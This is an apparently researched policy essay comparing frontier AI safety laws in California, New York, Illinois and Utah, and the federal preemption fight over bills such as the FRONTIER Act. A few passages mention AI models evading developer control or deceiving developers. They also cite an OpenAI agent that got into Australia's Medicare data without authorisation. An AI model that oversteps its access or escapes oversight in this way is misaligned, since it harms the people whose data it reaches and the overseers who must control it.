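Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties, such as publishing basic facts about each new model and reporting critical incidents.

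The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

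Developers have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. Each violation can cost up to $1 million, according to the law firm Cooley's comparison of the two states, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). For the smallest company with the full set of duties, that maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### New York: a law rewritten after it passed

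New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, began in March 2025 as a bill by two Democrats, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores. National Law Review (2025) said the bill seemed designed to answer criticisms of SB 1047. For example, it had no shutdown clause and placed no duties on cloud companies. But it forbade developers to deploy a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

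Both chambers passed the bill on 12 June 2025, the Senate by 58 votes to 1 (PRIA, *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*). Two of its 17 Senate sponsors were Republicans (BillTrack50, *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*, 2025).

New York's governor has unusual power over a bill after the legislature passes it. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) explains that the legislature traditionally holds a bill until the governor asks for it, which can be as late as December. The governor can then negotiate "chapter amendments", in which she signs the original bill and legislative leaders promise to pass a second one that changes it. The promise is not legally binding, but no legislature has yet broken one. Governor Kathy Hochul has made such changes to roughly one in seven of the bills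 she received.

Hochul proposed to replace almost the whole text with California's, and at first treated this as her best offer (Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025)). This resembled the take-it-or-leave-it proposal in Tsebelis's theory. If she had not acted by the end of the year, the bill would have died without a formal veto (IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*), so legislators who preferred a weak law to none had reason to accept. In her approval memo she wrote that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The complaint was reasonable for the ban on "unreasonable risk", since a developer could not be sure in advance what a court would consider unreasonable. But the industry had also lobbied her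 for changes (Ha (2025), *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*).

Accounts differ on when Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act. The legislative record and the sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), both give 19 December 2025. Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Under its own terms, the original act took effect on 19 March, 90 days after she signed it, so New York apparently had the stricter law for eight days. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

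The legislators did secure some of what they wanted. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows fines of $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator, which developers fund and large developers must register with. The office can issue regulations, and Cooley notes that it may consider additional reporting duties. New York could therefore strengthen its rules without another vote in the legislature, whereas California's law gives its agency no similar power.

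### Illinois: the audit returns

Illinois moved much faster. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, used a bill that had been in the Senate since January 2025 as a legislative vehicle. Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* shows that an amendment replaced the bill's entire text. The Senate passed the new version on 21 May 2026, and the legislature finished work on it by 29 May. Reusing an old bill probably left opponents little time to organise.

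The Illinois Senate vote on SB 315 was 52 to 5 (*Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026)), and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) rates the sponsorship "broadly bipartisan". Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July. According to the Daily Herald, he said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but that many of them were captive to special interests.

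The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* combines California's definitions and whistleblower protections with New York's 72-hour deadline, registration and fines. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party. The law takes effect in January 2027, but large developers do not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until January 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay gives the AI safety community about a year and a half to build the auditing expertise the law will require.

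| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE as passed (New York) | RAISE as amended (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Signed December 2025, replaced March 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 | Takes effect January 2027; main duties from 2028 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and at least $100m; some fine-tuned models | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations and $100m; some smaller models trained on their output | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
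| Companies with the heaviest duties | Any developer of such a model | Revenue over $500m | Over $100m spent on training frontier models | Revenue over $500m | Revenue over $500m |
| Stopping a model | Developer must be able to shut it down | No duty | Developer may not deploy it if the risk is unreasonable | No duty | No duty |
| Outside audit | Yearly | Optional | Not mentioned | Optional | Yearly |
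| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine: first, then repeat | 10%, then 30% of the model's computing cost | $1m each time | $10m, then $30m | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m |

Copying another state's law helps a legislature that may have only a few staff who understand AI, because it can start from wording that lawyers and companies have already argued over. It also lets a developer meet several states' rules with one compliance programme. But states also copy each other's gaps. Under the New York and Illinois laws, a developer has to report that a model escaped its control only if someone is killed or injured, the escape leads to a catastrophe, or the model deceived the developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The OpenAI agent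 that got into Australia's Medicare data injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report it. RAISE as passed was broader, and covered a model that acted without a user's request if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

### What happened to the shutdown duty

SB 1047's "kill switch", a requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, was one of its most controversial provisions, and CSIS thinks it lacked significant support among those with a stake in the bill. Critics had practical as well as commercial objections. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot switch off other people's copies. The final bill limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control, but a developer might still have hesitated to publish a model it could not recall.

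RAISE's ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models was a milder version of the same idea, applied before release, when the developer still had control. The version that passed in June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), also let the attorney general seek a court order to stop a violation. The amended law dropped the ban, and its section on violations provides only for fines. Illinois did not restore either provision.

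If a developer files its documents and follows its own framework, no authority in these three states can now use their frontier laws to keep a dangerous model off the market. CSIS uses Anthropic's decision to restrict its Mythos model to show why this matters. The restriction was consistent with voluntary commitments Anthropic had signed, but nobody could have forced the company to impose it, and another developer might have chosen differently. Opponents of a shutdown duty can reply that state officials are poorly placed to judge whether a model is too dangerous, and that a mistaken order could take away a tool that hospitals or security teams depend on.

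### What happened to the audit

The first draft of RAISE required a yearly independent audit. By the time the bill passed in June 2025, legislators had removed that requirement and the whistleblower section. MultiState reports that the audit had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness, and that Bores thought existing labour law already covered most of what the whistleblower section did. Cooley's comparison treats both provisions as part of the law that Hochul signed, but the bill's text shows that legislators had already removed them six months earlier.

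Newsom's expert group recommended independent assessment of risks in a report published the same week that New York passed its bill without an audit requirement. Californian legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July but removed it before the final vote. Large developers in California only have to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators.

Illinois enacted the independent audit requirement that the other two states had rejected, partly in the same words. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as introduced in March, required a developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit". The Illinois law repeats this phrase, the 90-day grace period for companies that newly qualify, and the requirements that auditors assess internal controls and that the lead auditor sign the results. It also tightened the rules on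 independence by barring the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and barring the developer from making payment depend on the result. But Illinois lets the developer black out trade secrets and security details, while New York's draft would have shown the attorney general the full report.

The auditor also checks only whether the company has complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass every year. This narrow scope makes the audit easier for industry to accept. The audit still has some value, because it makes it much harder for a company to write a strict framework and secretly ignore it. CSIS worries that auditors, who are often independent researchers, could face penalties themselves. The enacted text largely addresses this concern, since its main fines apply to large developers.

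In September 2026, California added two laws about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, both of which began as bills in 2025. The original version of AB 1405, by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, required AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of independence. This is a sensible first step if a later law is to make audits compulsory, because otherwise anyone could claim to be an independent auditor. The original version of SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, had the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and gave developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. CSIS reports that Virginia and Connecticut have also enacted laws based on independent verification organisations. The usual objection to such schemes is that developers who choose their own certifier may choose the most lenient one.

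### Why Anthropic and OpenAI backed some of the bills

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before the final votes. It argued that without a legal duty, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. It had published its own proposal for a transparency law while state legislators were working on their bills. CSIS notes that Anthropic meant the proposal as a recommendation to those legislators, and that it would have applied only to the largest developers.

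OpenAI changed its position more. It opposed SB 1047 because it wanted federal rules, but by May 2026 it had endorsed the approach that California, New York and Illinois share. Under this approach, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", several large states pass nearly identical laws that together act as a national standard, because no major developer can realistically ignore those markets. Normally Congress would set the standard and the states would work within it. This was a reasonable second choice for a company that wanted one set of rules and could not get them from Congress. MultiState also credits a "sudden change of heart" by a key voice in the debate with helping the Illinois bill, and OpenAI fits that description best.

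Critics suspect that companies supported these laws because the companies had already made them harmless, and a good deal of evidence supports this. CSIS attributes the loss of the strictest provisions partly to industry opposition, and it finds that the laws converged on what leading companies already did. The findings in New York's amended act also describe published frameworks as an existing industry practice. The fines fell too. The first draft of RAISE set them at up to 5% of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, or 15% for repeat violations. For a developer that had spent $1 billion, the maximum for a first violation would have been $50 million. Under the amended law, it is $1 million.

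Companies' defenders can reply that a firm trying to shape rules for its own benefit would usually burden its smaller rivals, whereas these laws mostly burden the largest developers. The laws also attach legal consequences to promises that companies used to make voluntarily. A large developer can now be fined for breaking its own framework or misleading the public about it, and must publish its reasons within 30 days if it weakens the framework. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets, takes this view. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

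The companies got much of what they wanted, but they did not write the laws alone. Gounardes and Bores say that technology lobbyists and investors spent millions trying to kill or weaken RAISE, which they probably would not have done if its original duties had been trivial. In Illinois, OpenAI endorsed an approach that this time included the audit.

### Whether weaker laws led to stronger ones

CSIS's finding that the strictest proposals failed fits SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act well. But it is based on only six state bills, and two were still pending in June 2026, including a Massachusetts bill about as mild as SB 53. Of the bills that became law, the strictest was enacted last.

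Supporters of gradual progress can point to how these laws built on one another. New York took California's text and added a regulator, faster reports and higher fines for repeat violations. Illinois took most of that and added an audit requirement. Both legislatures could tell worried members that another large state had already accepted the basic rules, so they had to debate only the additions.

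But SB 53 also weakened New York's law. Legislators there had passed a ban on dangerous deployments three months before Newsom signed SB 53, and Hochul then replaced it with the Californian text. CSIS calls this a "lock-in effect", in which a mild law becomes the benchmark for other bills. Without SB 53, Hochul might have accepted more of the original bill, or vetoed it as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047.

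Illinois is also weaker evidence for the gradual theory than it first appears. Legislators voted about a month after Anthropic restricted Mythos, so they may have accepted the audit because their view of the risk had changed, rather than because California and New York had already passed laws. Both explanations could be true, since a shock helps campaigners more when a draft law is ready. So far, states have added requirements for reporting and checking. None has restored the power to keep a model off the market, and the maximum fine for a first violation has stayed at $1 million.

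### Utah and the limits of Republican support

California, New York and Illinois are all Democratic strongholds. The best test in a Republican-led state was Utah's HB 286, the AI Transparency Act. Its author, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican who used to work in sales at Google. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a bill much like SB 53, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, a public safety plan and a 15-day deadline for incident reports. The bill would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue and required companies to publish a child protection plan if their chatbots had at least a million monthly users and were foreseeably accessible to children.

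A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill died in the Senate.

The president has no formal say in Utah's legislation, but the letter went to a fellow Republican who had great influence over which bills reached a vote. The same pressure had little effect where Democrats were in charge. Hochul signed RAISE a week after Donald Trump issued an order against state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025), and she presented it as a response to federal inaction. A campaign in a Republican state may therefore face an informal presidential veto.

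Republican legislators do not uniformly reject such laws. Only one New York senator and five in Illinois voted no, and after SB 315 became law, the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) described it without criticism in its opening summary. In Utah, Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican senator, Dan McCay, in the June primary and won with 69.5% of the vote. Voters may have had other reasons to prefer him, but his dispute with the White House evidently did not prevent his win. He will enter the state Senate in 2027 and could reintroduce the bill there.

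HB 286 also shows that mild bills do not always pass. It was hardly stricter than SB 53 and had a popular child safety provision, yet it failed at the same stage of political bargaining that SB 315 got through with an audit requirement. The letter was probably a major reason, though many state bills fail in the second chamber without federal intervention.

### Ballot measures

In some states, campaigners can bypass the legislature and the governor by collecting signatures to put a law to the voters. Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only California allows this for ordinary legislation. A proposal there needs about 550,000 valid signatures. If it passes, the governor cannot veto it, and legislators usually cannot amend it without voters' approval. This protects the law from lobbying after the vote, but it could also make a badly chosen compute threshold hard to correct.

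Ballot measures are expensive, which gives companies an advantage. The most prominent AI safety proposals for California's 2026 ballot concerned children's use of chatbots and were not frontier safety laws of the kind Wiener wrote. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, filed one and OpenAI filed a rival. In January 2026 they agreed to combine them. The threat of a public vote can therefore push a company to negotiate, but a company can also use a competing measure to improve its bargaining position.

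Local votes on data centres have been more successful. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 measures, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. These results show that a well-funded industry can lose at the ballot box, but opponents mainly complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution, so the votes are little evidence of whether voters support audits or safety frameworks.

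Cities also have limited power to pass stricter rules. The Illinois law reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so Chicago cannot add its own AI safety law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists this among the law's distinctive features. Local governments elsewhere can still refuse a data centre under their planning powers, but the developer can then train the same model in another town.

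## The United States: whether federal law should override state law

An act of Congress could override most of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted on frontier AI. Republicans in Washington have tried since May 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, at first without offering federal rules in return. In 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives instead proposed replacing the state laws with federal duties, some of them stricter.

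### Floors and ceilings

Preemption is the overriding of state law by federal law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes two forms. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation states that it displaces state law. It is implied when a court infers this without such a statement, for instance because nobody could obey both laws at once.

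Congress can write an express clause as a floor, which sets a minimum that states may exceed, or as a ceiling, which stops states from adding anything on the subject it covers.

Illinois, for example, requires a yearly audit. Suppose Congress required developers to publish a safety framework but did not mention audits. The Illinois audit would survive if the federal law were a floor, because it asks for more than the federal minimum. A federal ceiling on frontier safety rules would override it, and developers could stop the audits even though no federal audit had replaced them.

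### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI laws into their budget bill. It would have spared general laws that also apply to AI, but LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, says it would have replaced the rest with "essentially nothing". NCLC's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter to Congress from civil rights and consumer groups, called the moratorium's scope "sweeping".

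Senate rules help explain why the House put the moratorium in a budget bill. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats, but a procedure called reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. It also puts pressure on doubters in the governing party, who would have to reject the president's tax cuts to stop a clause they disliked. But every provision must have more than an incidental effect on federal spending or revenue, and a ban on state laws has no obvious effect of that kind. The House attached the moratorium to a plan for modernising federal computer systems, and senators later rewrote it as a condition on broadband funding.

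On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed it, voted for removal after a compromise on a shorter ban collapsed. That autumn Trump asked Congress to put a similar clause in the annual defence bill, according to The Star's *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI* (2025), but Congress left it out.

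### What an executive order can do

Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI rules counted as "onerous" would lose eligibility for part of a federal broadband fund.

An executive order is an instruction to federal officials. It can direct them to sue a state, and it can attach conditions to grants where Congress allows it. It can also direct agencies to draft regulations, which override state law if a statute gives the agency that power. It cannot repeal a state law or excuse a company from obeying one. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, made this argument within days of the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

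In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a draft policy statement declaring that federal regulation preempts a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the commission adopts the statement, a judge could reject it, because it would express only the agency's reading of the law.

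The order may still have influenced states by putting pressure on them. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a milder one before any court had ruled. The lawsuits were probably not the only reason, because Governor Jared Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original in 2024. But New York and Illinois still enacted their frontier laws after the order.

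### The March framework and the Great American AI Act

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws, which the order could not do. Its legislative framework, a set of non-binding recommendations, called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the framework also opposed new federal rule-making for AI. Under this plan, campaigners for frontier safety would have lost the state laws without gaining a regulator.

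The bargain came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who wanted more oversight of AI companies. On 4 June they published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have put safety duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For three years, states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use AI (Hendrix 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Two of the main sections on developers' duties would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, so the freeze on state laws and much of what companies gave in return would have ended at the same time.

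The draft's federal duties applied to a few frontier developers, but its freeze on state laws covered laws on the development of any AI model. Trahan's office confirmed that the freeze would apply to a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, as saying that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". LawAI called the draft a true compromise, in the sense that "everyone hates it", but trade groups for the software and technology industries supported it.

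The sponsors divided the draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that eleven bills containing most of the package passed the House Science Committee in July. The frontier safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. It had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

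| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly compliance auditor; register; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
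| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed organisation to judge whether its precautions are adequate |

The count of operations includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The spending test would cover a start-up that had raised billions but sold little, whereas the states' $500 million revenue test would exempt it from the heaviest duties.

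A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The bill would therefore cover a shrinking share of dangerous models as algorithms improve, unless Congress amended it.

### Reporting and verification

The bill's duty to report incidents is wider than New York's or Illinois's because it covers any loss of control over a frontier model, even if it does no harm. Had the bill been law, OpenAI would probably have had 72 hours to report its agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics after discovering it in August. The report would have gone to the US Commerce Department, but the bill would not have required anyone to tell the Australian government. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

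The yearly audit for large developers closely follows the one in Illinois and mainly checks whether a company keeps to its own framework. The independent verification organisations for the very large developers have the harder task of judging whether the framework and the precautions are good enough. Each organisation would need a federal licence, proof of independence from the industry, and access to the developer's unredacted records and systems.

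A verification organisation would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommendations, and the organisation would have another seven days to say whether that response is adequate. If the organisation found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill would not require developers to follow the recommendations, but its implementing regulations could.

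A model is "good enough" if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This standard could permit large risks. Suppose a model had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. Multiplying these gives an expected loss of $10 billion, so the model would pass if its expected benefits were $11 billion. A verifier could give disasters more weight than this, but the text does not require it. The developer would also supply most of the forecasts of benefits.

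### Emergency orders and penalties

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. None of the three state laws grants this power. The Secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, based on a preliminary judgement. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. An order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs.

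Developers could ask for a hearing, which the Secretary would have to hold and decide within 30 days, and the government would bear the burden of proof. They could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. This process would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

An emergency power held by the Secretary of Commerce would do little if the secretary did not want to use it. The secretary serves at the president's pleasure, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. In September he signed a largely voluntary accord with the heads of the leading companies. A later president might act differently, so the power would matter more over a decade than over two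 years.

Most violations would cost up to $1 million for each day they continued. A developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million, while the maximum for a first violation in New York or Illinois is $1 million. Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could lead to ten years in prison.

State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, could opt in to receive companies' reports and sue over most violations, though a federal lawsuit would take priority over theirs. In a question-and-answer paper on the June draft, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) wrote that shared enforcement keeps the federal government from being "a single point of failure". But only the Secretary could issue an emergency order.

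### What Section 9 would take from the states

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in disclosure about catastrophic risks, third-party audits and verification, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the laws the clause is aimed at, which would count against a state that argued an obligation already in force is not new.

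States would keep their general laws, their rules on how businesses and individuals use AI, their protections for minors and their control over what state agencies buy. California and Illinois could probably also keep their special protection for whistleblowers, which falls outside the three areas. A ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, like the one New York's legislature passed and its governor removed, also falls outside them on a plain reading, though companies would surely argue in court that it conflicts with the federal system of emergency orders.

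This is much narrower than the June draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group for AI regulation, accepted that the sponsors had dealt with some of its concerns but raised three more.

Its most serious concern is timing. Section 9 would take effect at once, but large developers would have a year before they had to publish a framework or hire an auditor. California's duty to publish a framework is already in force, so for up to a year developers could face less regulation than they do now. Verification would take longer still, because the government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and very large developers would have a year from the first licence. Their assessments might therefore begin 18 months or more after the bill became law.

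ARI also objects that the preemption never expires, whereas the June draft would have ended it after three years. It fears that loose drafting could override state rules that protect patients and consumers. The text supports that fear, because the part on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and is not clearly limited to catastrophes. A company might therefore use it to challenge a state rule on reporting the failures of medical AI.

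Section 9 also applies to developers that are not subject to the federal duties. For example, a state could not require the developer of a model trained with 10^25 operations to report on catastrophic risks, and federal law would not require those reports either.

### Trahan's rewrite

On 19 November, two weeks after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan published a summary of a new version that changes Section 9 to let states keep laws that protect the public more than the federal act, while overriding weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

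The floor would mainly protect a state's freedom to go further later, for example by lowering its compute threshold or, in New York's case, by using its power to add duties by regulation. It would do less for existing state laws. California's 15-day reporting deadline is weaker than the federal 72-hour one, the states' fines are lower, and Illinois's audit is close to the federal one. Someone would also have to decide whether to judge if a state law is "more protective" as a whole or clause by clause, since a law could be stricter on audits but laxer on deadlines.

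Trahan had not released the text of the new version by 29 November. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Obernolte hopes to pass the summer's legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Bills that Congress has not passed by then lapse, so he has only a few weeks.

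### The coalition behind the state laws

State politicians have been the most effective opponents of preemption, partly because many of them are Republicans. On 16 June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states sent Congress a letter asking it to reject the freeze in the Great American AI Act. Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the letter (Office of Senator Mike Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026)). Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House had helped to stop, also signed. The signatories warned that companies would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast.

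ARI assembled this letter and an earlier one, signed by more than 260 state legislators, against the 2025 moratorium. StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal* found that 51 people signed both, so about three-quarters of the 2026 signatories were new. Nearly 300 legislators signed another letter in November 2025, when Republicans were considering a preemption clause in the defence bill (Pluribus News' *State legislators say AI preemption would stifle policy innovation* (2025)). Each letter was signed by only a small share of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators, and the signatures partly reflect ARI's organising. The letters were useful because they showed members of Congress that politicians from their own party at home objected.

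Dozens of state attorneys general joined in, along with consumer groups and trade unions. Liz Shuler, head of the union federation AFL-CIO, said that any attempt to tie states' hands was "not acceptable" (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Most of these allies care more about children, workers or fraud than about losing control of a frontier model. A broad moratorium united them because it threatened all their causes. Section 9 spares most of those causes, so the coalition may be harder to hold together against a narrow ceiling on state law.

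### Is there a patchwork?

Companies argue that 50 different sets of rules would slow AI down and help China. Their best-known figure comes from Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, who estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. In the same analysis, he counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131.

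About $561 billion of that total, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If state laws barely slow adoption, most of the saving disappears. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of the value of preempting three frontier safety laws, which place no duties on the shops and hospitals that adopt AI.

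Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, gave a better argument at a panel in Washington on 1 December. He pointed out that some state laws require websites to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal data needed to do so (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He added that small firms suffer most from such conflicts and may withdraw from some states. Phil Weiser, Colorado's Democratic attorney general, also accepted that a patchwork of state laws was a real risk, but he opposed a broad moratorium without federal rules (Weiser, in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*).

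But these conflicts are mostly outside frontier safety. The three state laws are much alike, and their heaviest duties fall on large companies that can afford lawyers. The FRONTIER Act would remove these fairly consistent laws and leave states free to write conflicting rules on children's safety. The industry's fear is more reasonable when applied to future laws. If a dozen more states each require an audit with its own standards, a developer's safety staff might spend their time on paperwork.

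The main argument for letting states regulate is that they have acted and Congress has not. Fiefia called them "laboratories of democracy" and said of the proposed three-year freeze that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". This objection is stronger against Section 9, which has no end date. States can also correct a mistake with less harm, because a bad law in Utah does not bind Ohio.

Still, the states are poorly equipped for some of this work. A state regulator cannot easily judge classified evidence about biological weapons, and a model that escapes from a data centre in one state can do damage in all of them. Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. The case for federal frontier rules is therefore strong. There is much less reason to cancel state rules before federal ones are working, and the industry's evidence barely addresses that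 question.

### Preemption as something to trade

Campaigners have good reason to fear preemption because it can undo years of work in several states at once. But it is also what companies most want from Congress, so accepting it is the most valuable concession campaigners can offer in exchange for a federal law.

Companies judge a federal bill differently when the alternative is state laws rather than no rules. On the scale used earlier, where 0 is no binding rule and 10 is a very strict one, a senator who shares the industry's ideal of 2 would reject a federal law at 5 if the alternative were 0, but would prefer it if they expected the states to reach 9. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who will join the House leadership in January, asked the industry in November whether it would rather have one federal law or 50 state ones (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch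 Bill* (2026)).

The senator would prefer preemption without any federal rules, so campaigners can bargain only while they can block that option, as they did in 2025. The 99–1 vote helped make the later bargain possible because it showed Obernolte and the industry that they would have to offer something in return for preemption.

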